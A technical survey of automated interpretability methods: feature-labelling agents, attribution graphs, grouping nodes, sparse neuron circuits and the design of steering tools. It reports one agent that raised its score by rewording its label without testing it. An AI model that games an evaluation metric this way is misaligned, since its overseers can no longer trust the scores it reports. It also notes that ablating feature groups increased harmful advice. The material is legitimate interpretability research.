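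The agent started well on feature 7. It read the feature's record, guessed that the feature had several meanings, and tested four theories in five rounds. It then reworded its label 45 times in a row without running another test, which raised the score by about 2%. Results from van der Ben and colleagues suggest that a gain this small could easily be noise, because the fuzzing score changes with wording even when the meaning stays the same.

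Giving the agent its own score seems to have hurt its labelling. In several runs it reached a correct label and then refined it into a worse one. As the researchers adjusted its instructions, its labels also became more like Delphi's, and the two methods' scores correlated at 0.81 across features. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both Delphi and the agent.

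The memory tools helped more. Runs lasted between 60,000 and 350,000 tokens, and the agent tended to base its label on its latest findings and neglect earlier ones. Saving observations with `remember_insight` and reading them back before writing the label consistently improved the result.

### A ceiling, or the wrong score?

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that feature quality may limit how well any label can do. If a feature mixes several meanings or covers only part of a concept, no short label will predict it well, however carefully an agent investigates. They report, as weak evidence, that all three methods did worse on features whose activations were spread over many different tokens. The best score for each feature averaged 91.6% for the five features most concentrated on a single token and 76.7% for the five least concentrated.

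Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, provide some independent support. They had a model write ten new texts similar to a feature's activating passages, without using a label, and counted how many activated the feature. In a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 82 of the 1,347 tested features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 activated on a fifth or fewer. Human annotators who did not know where the texts came from rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real passages, compared with 83% of real passages, so the features were missing text that they should have covered.

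The problem seems less common than Parkhamchuk and Payne imply. They cite this work as showing that most interpretable features are unreliable in this way, but 82 of 1,347 (6%) were, and most features in that SAE scored well. The share across all features could be higher, because Tian and colleagues had already removed about 80% of their sample, mainly features that were too rare or did not activate on shortened versions of their own passages.

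Alternatively, the score may measure how easily a model can apply a label, whether or not the label is accurate. EleutherAI, which makes Delphi, raises the related concern in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* that scores based on labels make it hard to separate a feature's interpretability from the quality of the label and the scoring.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows that a rule can score well on fuzzing tests without using the label. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests cut each activating passage so that its strongest token usually falls in the middle. Chen wrote a rule that answers yes whenever the middle token is marked. On tests for 500 GPT-2 features, it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating passages) of 0.979, while the language models that were given the labels reached 0.838. Chen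 had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, but a rule that uses only the number of marks, and so relies less on the reconstruction, still reached 0.969. Current versions of Delphi have a similar flaw, because they mark the same position in every non-activating passage.

This doesn't explain why the human experts scored badly. If Parkhamchuk and Payne's scoring model had relied on the position of the marks, all the labels would have scored about the same. Chen also found little sign that the language models used the shortcut, although only 16 test items per model could have revealed it.

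Feature 7 is better evidence because its label passed the researchers' own tests and still scored below chance, so the low score came from the scoring model, not the feature. The evidence for a ceiling depends on the same score, so it can't show whether spread-out features are harder to describe or just harder for the scoring model to judge. Some features probably have a ceiling, but the expert results are stronger evidence against the score.

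### SAGE

Han and colleagues built SAGE around tests on new text, and the agent can't skip them. GPT-5 plays four roles. An explainer reads ten top passages and proposes four hypotheses, including at least one about what should not activate the feature. A designer writes a test text for each, and the software measures the activation. An analyser then chooses one of four outcomes:

- *accept* the hypothesis if the activation is strong and as predicted
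- *reject* it if repeated tests fail
- *refine* it if the match is partial, and write a new test
- *refute*, which means keeping the hypothesis but trying a different text to find out why the prediction failed

A reviewer checks for gaps in the evidence and can request more tests, for up to three rounds. If several separate hypotheses survive, the final label includes all of them. This suits features with more than one meaning, which a single hypothesis describes poorly.

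The researchers tested 120 features from three models and compared SAGE's labels with one-shot labels in Neuronpedia's style, also written by GPT-5, on two scores. For *generative accuracy*, a model writes new sentences from the label alone, and the score is the share that strongly activate the feature. *Predictive accuracy* is the correlation between the feature's real activations on stored passages and those a model predicts from the label, so it is closer to detection and fuzzing.

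Across the twelve combinations of model and layer, SAGE raised average generative accuracy from 0.30 to 0.59 and average predictive accuracy from 0.64 to 0.71. The one-shot labels were worst in late layers. At layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, 12% of the sentences written from them activated the feature, compared with 67% for SAGE's labels. For one Qwen3-4B feature, the one-shot label covered English negative contractions in general, but the feature did not activate on "won't" or "don't" in tests. SAGE's label was limited to "can't".

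However, generative accuracy favours narrow labels. If a feature responds to ten words and the label names only one of them, every sentence written from the label may still activate the feature. The gain in predictive accuracy, though smaller, is important because it suggests that SAGE's labels did not succeed only by being narrow.

### InterpAgent

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, divide the work between two agents under a supervisor. The first finds features related to a user's request. For Spanish, for example, it compares activations on Spanish prompts with activations on other prompts and keeps the features that differ most. The second explains a feature by writing 12 texts that should activate it and 12 matched texts that should not. It ranks competing labels on seven measures, including versions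 of detection and fuzzing, and rewrites the label to fix its weakest points. It stops when the top label no longer changes, the label's rank no longer improves and new negative texts reveal no further mistakes, or when it runs out of rounds.

With GPT-4o-mini, this took 13 model calls, about 17,000 tokens and $0.006 per feature. A one-shot label cost $0.0002.

In the main result, a refined label ranked above the one-shot label for 64% of features with GPT-4o-mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude Sonnet 4. These figures are weak evidence of improvement because each one-shot label was compared with up to four refined ones. If all five labels were equally good, a refined label would rank first about 80% of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that, and the result for GPT-4o-mini is well below it.

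The individual cases are more convincing. Neuronpedia labeled one layer 0 feature as knowledge and understanding of technology, but texts written to match that label activated the feature no more than control texts did. The agent found that the feature responded to informal French, and texts written to match this new label scored 2.5 standard deviations above the controls.

The same case also shows how noisy small tests are. Another refined label described informal French in almost the same way, but its activating texts scored 0.7 standard deviations below the controls. The difference in results must therefore come from the texts. An agent that accepts or rejects a label after one batch of 24 texts could easily be wrong, so it should probably write a second batch before rejecting a label.

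### DAFI

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) introduced Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation (DAFI), which writes a feature's label in three parts: what activates the feature, what it makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. For example, a tourism feature promotes names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Among 215 features whose input and output descriptions passed the researchers' tests, 71% had different meanings at input and output. If this is typical, a label based only on input passages leaves out a large part of what most features do.

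**Probing with single tokens.** DAFI can start testing a feature without any stored passages. It runs each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in Gemma's vocabulary through the model, preceded only by a beginning-of-text marker. The agent can then add context. One feature did not activate on any token alone, but it activated on 39 tokens after the word "Despite", including "soundness" and "flawless". For another feature, Neuronpedia's examples mostly showed the English word "the", while the token scan found Italian words such as "nel" and "nella".

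The scan saves computing time only when the agent needs a few features. The model processed an average of 0.59 million tokens for one feature, 87% fewer than the 4.72 million used for Neuronpedia's records. For 100 features, the total rose to 8.79 million, because the extra scans that the agent requested for one feature were not shared with the others. Single tokens are also poorer evidence, since labels that started from them had an average input score of 88.5%, compared with 91.4% for labels that started from Neuronpedia's passages.

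**Scoring the input.** The input score combines positive and negative tests. A model writes texts that should activate the feature and texts about neighbouring concepts that should not. If A is the share of the first group that activates the feature and B is the share of the second group that does not, the score is

S = 2AB / (A + B)

A vague label that is correct on every positive test (A = 1) but only 40% of the negative ones (B = 0.4) scores 0.57, whereas a simple average would give 0.7. To pass, both A and B must reach 0.8.

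**Scoring the output.** To score the second part, DAFI turns the feature up in a context that already activates it and records which tokens become more or less likely. An early version rewarded a label only for covering promoted tokens, so a label could score well just by being broad. A later version added a penalty for covering suppressed tokens. Steering is built into the procedure, so it can't go unused as it did in Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent.

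The agent's repairs depend on which test failed. If too few positive texts activate the feature, the agent narrows the label and writes new texts. If a neighbouring concept activates it, the agent adds an exclusion. The agent reruns only the affected steps, for at most ten rounds, and returns the best round instead of the last because further refinement can make a good label worse. Across 250 features, the share that passed all three parts rose from 8% for the first draft to 80%.

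The agent also saves successful repairs as written notes, called skills, and reads them when it works on later features. Of 50 features that had not contributed to the notes, 58.0% passed all three parts without skills, and 92.0% passed after the agent had worked through 120 other features. The average number of rounds fell from 4.00 to 2.42. Most of the gain came from the first 20 features. On a different model, Qwen3-1.7B, the notes raised the output score from 41.7% to 49.0% and reduced token use by 14.5%.

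DAFI's scores need some caution because the agent works towards the same tests that the researchers report. One approved repair is to write new positive texts, so a label can pass partly because the new texts are easier. The agent may also learn from the skills how to pass the tests as well as how to understand features. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was both the agent and the judge. To check the judging, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol judge the same labels, and it agreed on 87% of the pass decisions for the output score and 80% for the connection between input and output. Two human experts agreed with more than 92% of the decisions about the connection in a sample of 40 features. None of these checks covered the input texts.

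### Why some studies found gains

| Study | Agent's model | Compared with | Score on stored passages | Score on new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Delphi's one-shot labels | 83.8% → 81.6% | Not measured |
| Han and colleagues | GPT-5 | One-shot labels | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.30 → 0.59 |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | The agent's first draft | Not measured | 83.3% → 93.3% |

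The type of score seems to explain much of the difference. Han and colleagues applied both types to the same features with the same model, and the gain was about four times as large on new text as on stored passages. Parkhamchuk and Payne scored labels only on stored passages, where one-shot labels already do well. Much of their agent's effort went to finding where a label fails on new text, which the score did not measure.

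That can't fully explain the difference, because SAGE also improved slightly on stored passages and the SPAR agent didn't. The SPAR agent used a smaller model. It could also reword its label without testing it, which was an easier way to raise the score, whereas SAGE has to test a hypothesis before accepting it. Since the studies differ in all these ways, they can't show how much each difference matters.

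A better test would be whether the labels help with another task. Liu and colleagues tried this with AxBench, a benchmark that measures how well steering pushes a model's text towards a given concept. A judge read DAFI's labels and scores for 500 concept-feature pairs and chose the features that looked suitable for steering. Steering with these features scored 23% better than using all the features, and 31% better than a published method that selects features only by their effect on the output.

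## Moving through an attribution graph

A feature's label describes what the feature responds to in general. To learn what activated the feature on the Dallas prompt and what it affected, the agent needs an attribution graph. Even a pruned graph can have tens of thousands of edges, so the interface designer has to decide how much of it the agent reads and in what order.

### Building the graph

Ameisen and colleagues first run the target model on the prompt and record its activations. They then replace each MLP with transcoder features and, at each layer and token position, add back a fixed error term for whatever the features don't reproduce. These terms are the graph's error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones.

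The software also fixes the attention patterns and the factors the model uses to rescale its activations at their values on this prompt. This *local replacement model* gives exactly the same output as the target on the unchanged prompt, but the two can react differently to a change. When the researchers altered a feature, the effects one layer later were similar in both models (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew over later layers.

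Because so much is fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear:

edge weight = a × w

Here a is the activation of the earlier feature, and w is the combined strength of all direct routes between the two, including routes through the frozen attention patterns. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 8 and w is 0.5, the edge weight is 4. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its total input, so if that total is 5, "Dallas" supplies 80% of it. The software needs one backward pass from each node whose incoming edges it computes, so the computation grows with the number of active features.

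### Influence and pruning

The "Dallas" token can matter a great deal to "Austin" without having a strong edge to it, because most of its effect runs through Texas features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate each node's *influence*, which counts every path to the output. They take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for the node it enters, so that every node's incoming shares add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If A is the table of all these shares, then

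B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A holds the paths of one step, A² the paths of two steps, and so on, and I is the identity matrix. Each entry of B is the combined strength of all paths between two nodes. If the graph has several possible next tokens, a node's influence is its average over them, weighted by their probabilities.

In an invented graph, the only output, "Austin", gets 60% of its input from a Texas feature, 20% from a "say a capital" feature, 10% directly from the "Dallas" token and 10% from an error node. The Texas feature gets 80% of its input from "Dallas" and the rest from an error node. The "say a capital" feature gets 75% from the token "capital" and the rest from an error node.

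| Node | Influence on "Austin" | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Texas feature | 0.60 | Direct edge |
| "Dallas" token | 0.58 | 0.8 × 0.6, plus 0.1 for the direct edge |
| "Say a capital" feature | 0.20 | Direct edge |
| "capital" token | 0.15 | 0.75 × 0.2 |
| Error node into the Texas feature | 0.12 | 0.2 × 0.6 |
| Error node into "Austin" | 0.10 | Direct edge |
| Error node into "say a capital" | 0.05 | 0.25 × 0.2 |

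"Dallas" has a direct edge of only 0.10, but it is nearly as influential as the Texas feature.

Pruning ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they cover a chosen share of the total influence, by default 80%. It then does the same for the remaining edges, with a default of 98%. Ameisen and colleagues picked both thresholds by hand and call the choice arbitrary. These settings typically reduce the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold.

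In the example, the top four nodes hold 85% of the total, so pruning keeps them and removes all three error nodes. The agent would then not see that error nodes are the source of 27% of what reaches "Austin" (0.12 + 0.10 + 0.05). A graph tool should therefore report the share that comes from error nodes before pruning. The method's paper measures this with the *replacement score*, the share of influence that travels from the input tokens to the output through features alone. On one example prompt, it was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with transcoders that each cover a single layer.

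The paper also shows how much a stricter threshold reduces completeness, using a prompt that the model completes with an acronym. *Completeness* is the share of the nodes' input, weighted by influence, that comes from nodes still in the graph rather than from error nodes or pruned nodes.

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 |
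| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Influence is a reasonable guide to what matters in the real model. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts, and influence predicted the change in the output better than direct edge weights or activation size. Between pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the measured effect of ablation was 0.72. But influence ignores sign, because the calculation uses absolute values. A feature that pushes strongly against "Austin" ranks as high as one that pushes equally strongly for it, so an agent that gets only influence scores can't tell them apart.

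### circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia's graph service

Anthropic released circuit-tracer, an open-source library for computing attribution graphs, in May 2025 to let others build on the research (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). According to Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (*circuit-tracer*, 2025), a user loads a model and a set of transcoders, then calls `attribute(model, prompt)`, which returns a graph object with the weight of every edge. A second call prunes the graph and writes it to files.

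The main settings appear in the table, with values from published uses.

| Setting | What it controls | Values in use |
|---|---|---|
| `max_n_logits` | How many candidate next tokens to trace back from | 10 |
| `desired_logit_prob` | Fewer candidates, if they already cover this much probability | 0.95 |
| `max_feature_nodes` | The largest number of features to include | 5,000 |
| `node_threshold` | Share of influence that the kept nodes must cover | 0.8 |
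| `edge_threshold` | Share of influence that the kept edges must cover | 0.98, 0.95 or 0.85 |

The edge threshold is 0.98 in the method's paper and 0.95 in the library's example. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) uses 0.85 for graphs requested from Neuronpedia. An agent that compares two graphs made with different settings could mistake a missing edge for a difference between the prompts, so the tool should return the settings with every graph.

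The library can also trace back from the difference between two tokens' logits. On the Dallas prompt, an agent could ask what favours "Austin" over "Sacramento". The resulting graph should mostly leave out features that promote any capital city and concentrate on those that identify the state.

Neuronpedia's graph file format has a block of information about the prompt and settings, a list of nodes, a list of edges and a saved state for the viewer. Each node has an identifier such as 21_5943_10, which means feature 5943 in layer 21 at token position 10. To look up a feature's record, an agent needs the layer and index from this identifier, not the combined number in the node's `feature` field. Optional fields hold the node's activation and influence. The format description doesn't specify whether "influence" is the node's own share or a running total, so the agent's tool schema should specify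 which it is.

The saved state also holds *supernodes*, which are groups of features that a user treats as one. In Neuronpedia's example graph for the Dallas prompt, a person grouped six features at the token "Dallas", from layers 4 to 20, into a "Texas" supernode. Feature 5943, which Neuronpedia labels "cities", belongs to a supernode named "capital cities / say a capital city". An agent that opens this graph also gets the groups, because Neuronpedia stores them in the graph's web address.

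circuit-tracer works only on models with a transcoder for every MLP. Hanna and colleagues list public sets for Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B and the Qwen-3 models from 0.6B to 14B parameters. They recommend at least 15 GB of graphics memory for Gemma-2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. Training new transcoders is expensive. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics chip, for a modest cross-layer set on Gemma-2 2B, and about 3,800 hours for a larger set on the 9B model.

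Neuronpedia runs the library on its own machines for a few small models. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, August 2025) reported a limit of 64 tokens per prompt and a new way to steer nodes and supernodes from the graph page. Long prompts are a problem for local users too, since the number of active features grows with prompt length and the table of edges grows with its square. An agent investigating a long conversation therefore has to choose a short passage first or cap the number of features.

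### The whole graph or a few nodes at a time

The simplest graph tool returns the entire pruned graph as text. If the graph has 5,000 edges and the tool writes each one as two short node names and a weight, at about 12 tokens per edge, the output is about 60,000 tokens. Neuronpedia's file format, with its field names and 17-digit weights, would probably take about three times as many.

The alternative is to let the agent search backwards from the output. It asks for the strongest inputs to "Austin" and gets three. It then asks for the three strongest inputs to each of those, and again for each of the nine that come back. That makes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 calls. At about 400 tokens per call, including a label for each node, the search takes 5,200 tokens, less than a tenth of the cost of the whole graph. (The agent also rereads earlier results on each new call, which adds to the cost.)

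The search returns 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 edges out of 5,000, or less than 1%. A fourth level would raise the calls from 13 to 40 and token use to 16,000. The search works best when paths are short. In Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with single-layer ones. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, the single-layer graph had a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. A three-level search would end partway along this path without reaching the input.

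Cross-layer transcoders shorten such chains by merging the repeated features into one. This makes the agent's job easier, but the target model may perform the computation in several steps, in which case the graph's structure differs from the model's.

For small graphs, it is better to give the agent the whole graph. A graph of 27 nodes can have at most 27 × 26 / 2 = 351 edges, because edges only run forwards, so it takes at most about 4,200 tokens. That is fewer than the search uses, and the agent misses nothing that survived pruning. With these figures, the two approaches use the same number of tokens at about 430 edges. However, the pruned graph can be incomplete. In the acronym example, completeness was only 0.58 at 27 nodes.

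For larger graphs, an agent needs three kinds of calls. The last column of the table lists what each call should return to show the agent what it hasn't seen.

| Call | Main result | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest inputs to this node | The top few inputs, with signed weights and labels | How many inputs the tool left out, and their combined share |
| Paths between two nodes | The strongest paths, with their strengths | The total strength of all paths |
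| Collapse these nodes | One group, with its edges recalculated | Any members that push the output in opposite directions |

The path call takes little compute because the matrix B already contains the total. For "Dallas" and "Austin" in the invented graph above, it would return the route through Texas (0.48), the direct route (0.10) and the total of 0.58. Since the two routes add up to the total, the agent would know that there are no others. In a real graph, the listed paths might cover only a small part of the total, and the agent would then have reason to group nodes before drawing any conclusion.

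Keeping three parents for every node wastes calls on branches that barely affect the output. Ameisen and colleagues face the same problem with long prompts, where computing every edge is impractical. Their software ranks the nodes found so far across the whole graph by influence, computes the inputs to the top ones, updates the ranking and repeats until it reaches a target number of nodes. It counts unexplored nodes as errors. An agent could search the same way with a call that returns the most influential nodes it hasn't yet opened and the share of influence that remains unexplored. The agent could use that share to decide whether to continue.

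### What a narrow search misses

Suppose the "Austin" node has 40 inputs whose absolute weights add up to 24. The top three are 5.2, 4.6 (a Texas feature) and 1.1, which add up to 10.9, or 45% of the total. If the agent follows only the top three inputs at each node, and they cover 45% every time, its paths carry 0.45³, or about 9%, of the influence that arrives over three steps.

Many of the missing inputs may also represent the same concept. If 20 of the other 37 are weak Texas features with a weight of 0.35 each, they add up to 7.0, more than the strongest single input. With the Texas feature that the agent did find, the total is 11.6, almost half of all the input to "Austin". An agent that ablated only the feature it found would remove 4.6 of this and could again mistake a partial effect for evidence of a second route. If the agent grouped the Texas features before ranking the inputs,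 Texas would be at the top of the list.

Error nodes are a harder problem, because they have no inputs to follow. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware written with scrambled capital letters, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal features came from. If a tool returns only labeled features, the agent will see the small part the transcoders captured and may treat it as the full explanation. The tool should list error nodes among the inputs, with their weights, and mark them as unexplained.

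An attribution graph can miss the whole mechanism when it lies in attention, even if the graph has few error nodes. The same researchers asked Claude which of three years World War II ended in, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the text following "(b)". It didn't show why the model attended to that option, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. An agent could follow every edge correctly without learning how the model recognised the right year.

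Newer graphs partly fill this gap. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include attention nodes, based on work by the research group OpenMOSS. For each attention node, the file can list the pairs of features that led the model to attend from one token position to another. A tool could return this list in a separate call, so that agents read the extra text only when they need it. Neuronpedia offers these graphs for one small model.

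Finally, a graph contains only active features. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that known names, such as Michael Jordan, switch off. The model answers a question about Jordan partly because these features are off, so the graph leaves out part of the explanation. The researchers found the features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people. An agent can do the same if the tool accepts two graphs and returns the features active in only one, but the agent has to think of the second prompt itself.

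### Grouping nodes

After the agent groups nodes, the tool has to recalculate the edges between groups. Adding up the original weights would overstate the role of features that mainly pass a signal around within their own group. Ameisen and colleagues therefore give each feature in the receiving group a weight equal to the share of its input that comes from outside the group:

group edge = Σ (outside share × input from the source group) / Σ (outside share)

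Suppose a Texas group has two features. The first gets 60% of its input from the Dallas group and none from its own group, so its outside share is 1. The second gets 20% from the Dallas group and 75% from the first Texas feature, so its outside share is 0.25. The edge from the Dallas group to the Texas group is the average of the two Dallas inputs, weighted by outside share: (1 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2) / 1.25 = 0.52. A simple average would give 0.4, understating Dallas's importance.

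Deciding which features belong together is the difficult part. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering and found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. Annotating one graph by hand can take one to two hours. Several later projects have automated at least part of this work, and they differ in the information they use.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* by Patel, Zhang and Hu groups features using only their descriptions. GPT-5 mini writes each description from five passages and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into groups, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and merges or drops groups. It is not given the graph's edges or the features' layers and positions.

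This was enough for simple questions. On 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries, the method found a group for the intermediate step in 97. In two of the others it missed features for that step that were in the graph, and in the third the pruned graph had no such features. Suppressing the groups made the correct answer less likely. The method cost about $0.05 for a graph of 40 to 80 features and about $0.60 for one of 585. On arithmetic prompts, though, the labels were too coarse to show the steps that researchers already know the model takes.

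The researchers also compared the automatic groups with human groups from 15 annotated graphs. Given a description of a group, a model had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 81% of the time for automatic groups made from the top 50 features and 67% of the time for human groups. This test favours the automatic method, because the grouping and the test both rely on the same kind of written description. When the model had to recognise text passages that activate a group, it scored 82% for both.

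Birardi and Paulo group features by their behaviour instead of their labels. They run each feature on four or five extra prompts with similar wording and different content. A feature that peaks on "Texas" in all of them goes into a Texas group, and one that peaks just before the word "capital" goes into a "say capital" group. A language model writes the prompts, but fixed rules sort the features, so a researcher can trace every assignment to a threshold. For the Dallas prompt, the rules put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, with a replacement score of 0.53. The much smaller human version on Neuronpedia scores 0.30.

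The test of the groups was to suppress the features for one state and amplify those for another. With Dallas as the target, the automatic groups changed the answer to "Austin" for 40 of 49 source states, compared with 38 for the human groups and none for random features. Choosing features by influence alone worked for at most 6 of the 49, even with about 100 features. This is a concern for any tool that returns a ranked list, because the most influential nodes on a prompt were not a useful set to intervene on until they were sorted by role.

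The overall rate was 72.8% across all 2,450 pairs of states, but it counts the best of seven combinations of groups, with a search for the right strength when the default failed. The random and influence-ranked comparisons also used the strength search, and reached 0.7% and 4.2%. The method did much worse on prompts about painters, at 18.9%.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much each input token contributed to each neuron and how much each neuron contributed to each possible output, then groups neurons with similar profiles. Language models describe the groups. In the main version, only 0.1% of pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14% for a standard clustering method on the same data. If a "collapse" call merges neurons with opposite effects, those effects cancel out and the group can look unimportant.

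On a Dallas prompt, setting most groups to zero had little effect on the most likely answers, but a few groups had notable effects that matched their descriptions. The target model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the "Dallas Texas" group to zero lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. The system also found two groups behind a prompt that gets the target model to give dangerous advice about pills. Setting one to zero raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, and doubling the other raised it to 90%. On eight groups, descriptions written by a model scored about the same as an expert's for what activates a group and higher for its effect on the output (0.81 against 0.65), but the model's figure is the best of 20 attempts.

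In all three projects, software follows a fixed sequence of steps, and no agent chooses where to look next. *Circuit Oracle*, by Tan, Kabir and colleagues, comes closest to an agent that moves through a graph. Its multi-agent system takes a plain-language question, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features, and follows edges over several steps to answer it. Tan, Kabir and colleagues test the system on tasks that include finding spurious features in the circuits behind probes (small classifiers that read a model's activations) and drawing out knowledge that a model hides.

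This kind of search can show that an output depends on a spurious feature, because one strong path from an irrelevant feature is enough evidence. To be sure that there is no such dependence, the agent would have to cover most of the influence in the graph. If the tool reported the share left unexplored, the agent could limit its claim, for example to "none among the paths that carry 70% of the influence".

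No published study appears to compare graph interfaces while keeping the agent, graphs and questions the same. The case for stepwise calls therefore relies on token counts and indirect evidence about grouping. A strong model with a large context window may well do better with the whole graph, at least when the graph fits.

### Circuits of about a hundred neurons

A graph with fewer nodes would make much of this easier. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, show that raw neurons can give very small circuits, which goes against the usual reason for training transcoders and SAEs. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They ranked neurons by estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top ones and set all other MLP neurons to their average. If m is the difference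 in score between the correct and incorrect verb, then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with everything averaged) / (m of the full model − m with everything averaged)

A perfect circuit scores 1, and about 200 neurons came close to that on 40 new pairs per task. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and removing them eliminated nearly all of its preference for the correct verb.

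Earlier studies had found much larger neuron circuits, for two reasons. Many of them looked at the MLP's output, after the model has mixed the neurons together, where circuits were about 100 times bigger. They also used an attribution method that is noisy in deep models and needed ten backward passes here, while the newer method needs one. When neurons were measured before the mixing and attributed with the newer method, they did as well as SAE features.

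The main advantage for an agent is that neurons are part of the target model, so the software needs no transcoders. It can build graphs for models that have none, including privately fine-tuned ones, and the graphs have no error nodes for reconstruction mistakes. At 12 tokens per edge, 1,000 edges between 100 neurons would take only 12,000 tokens.

A list of 100 neurons may still be hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features scored substantially better than neurons on their measures of interpretability, although they tested a different model and kept only strongly active neurons. An agent may use the tokens it saves on edges to work out what each neuron does. The test also left the attention layers running normally, so the circuit doesn't fully explain how the model picks the verb.

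*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) includes attention and finds an even smaller circuit. For subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, a small open model, it describes 18 neurons and one attention head, which carries the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. This circuit has about 1/6000 as many neurons as the full set and works nearly as well. Other neurons and at least one other head also carry agreement information, so the paper doesn't present the circuit as the complete mechanism.

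Agreement is also a narrow task with only two competing answers. Answering the Dallas prompt requires a fact about a city, a fact about a state and a decision to name a capital. Questions about refusals or hidden motives probably involve far more. The small circuits show that an agent doesn't always need thousands of nodes, but a tool can't assume that 100 will be enough. It could start with the smallest set that reaches a chosen faithfulness, report that faithfulness, and add nodes when the agent asks.

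## Steering, ablation and patching calls

An agent can read a feature's record and find its place in a graph without learning how removing the feature would change the target model's behaviour. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's interpretability notes for May 2026, describe two features whose records look almost the same. They asked a model for the colour of grass, and it answered "Green". Both features were active on the same token, in similar middle layers. Both had top passages about the colour green in code, and nearly all the tokens they promoted were related to green. Inhibiting feature A left the answer as "Green", but inhibiting feature B changed it to "Red".

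Feature A did affect the answer to a different question. Its strongest downstream connections were to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that web pages use for colours. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting A changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). An agent that tested A only on the grass prompt could easily have concluded that it had no effect.

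Goel and colleagues also checked how well a model can predict such results without running the experiment. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, where only one feature in each group changed the answer to a given prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random ranking gives 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 from the top passages alone, 0.446 with the promoted tokens added, and 0.355 with each feature's main downstream connections as well. Ten groups is a small sample, and because the researchers chose them to be confusing, ordinary features may be easier to tell apart. Even so, a feature record should probably list downstream connections, though an agent that has them still needs a call that changes the model.

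### What each operation does to an activation

In the formulas below, h, d and a are again the activation, the feature's direction and its strength, and h′ is the changed activation.

| Operation | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | h′ = h + s·d | Add the direction with strength s |
| Zero ablation | h′ = h − a·d | Remove the feature's contribution |
| Mean ablation | h′ = h + (ā − a)·d | Set the feature to its average, ā |
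| Patching | h′ = h* | Use the activation h* from a run on a counterfactual prompt |

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov et al., 2026) uses one formula for several of these edits to a single feature: h′ = h + (τ − a)·d, where τ is the feature's target value. Setting τ to 0 or to the feature's average ablates the feature, and setting it above the current value a steers the feature upward. Setting τ to the feature's value on another prompt patches that feature. A tool could therefore offer a single call with a `value` argument, so the agent wouldn't have to read three schemas.

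This formula also preserves whatever the SAE failed to capture. If a tool instead encoded h with the SAE, set the feature to zero and replaced h with the decoded result, the target would lose the SAE's reconstruction error along with the feature. Replacing h with its reconstruction could change the target's output even if the agent had edited nothing. Paulo and colleagues avoid this by computing the error first and adding it back after the edit.

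### The arguments a call must fix

| Argument | What it decides | Example for the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Where the edit starts and ends | 16 to 21 |
| Token positions | Which tokens the edit applies to | "Dallas" only |
| Value or strength | The size of the edit, and whether the number is a target, an added amount or a multiplier | Set to 0 |
| Attention | Whether the model recomputes its attention patterns after the edit | Recomputed |
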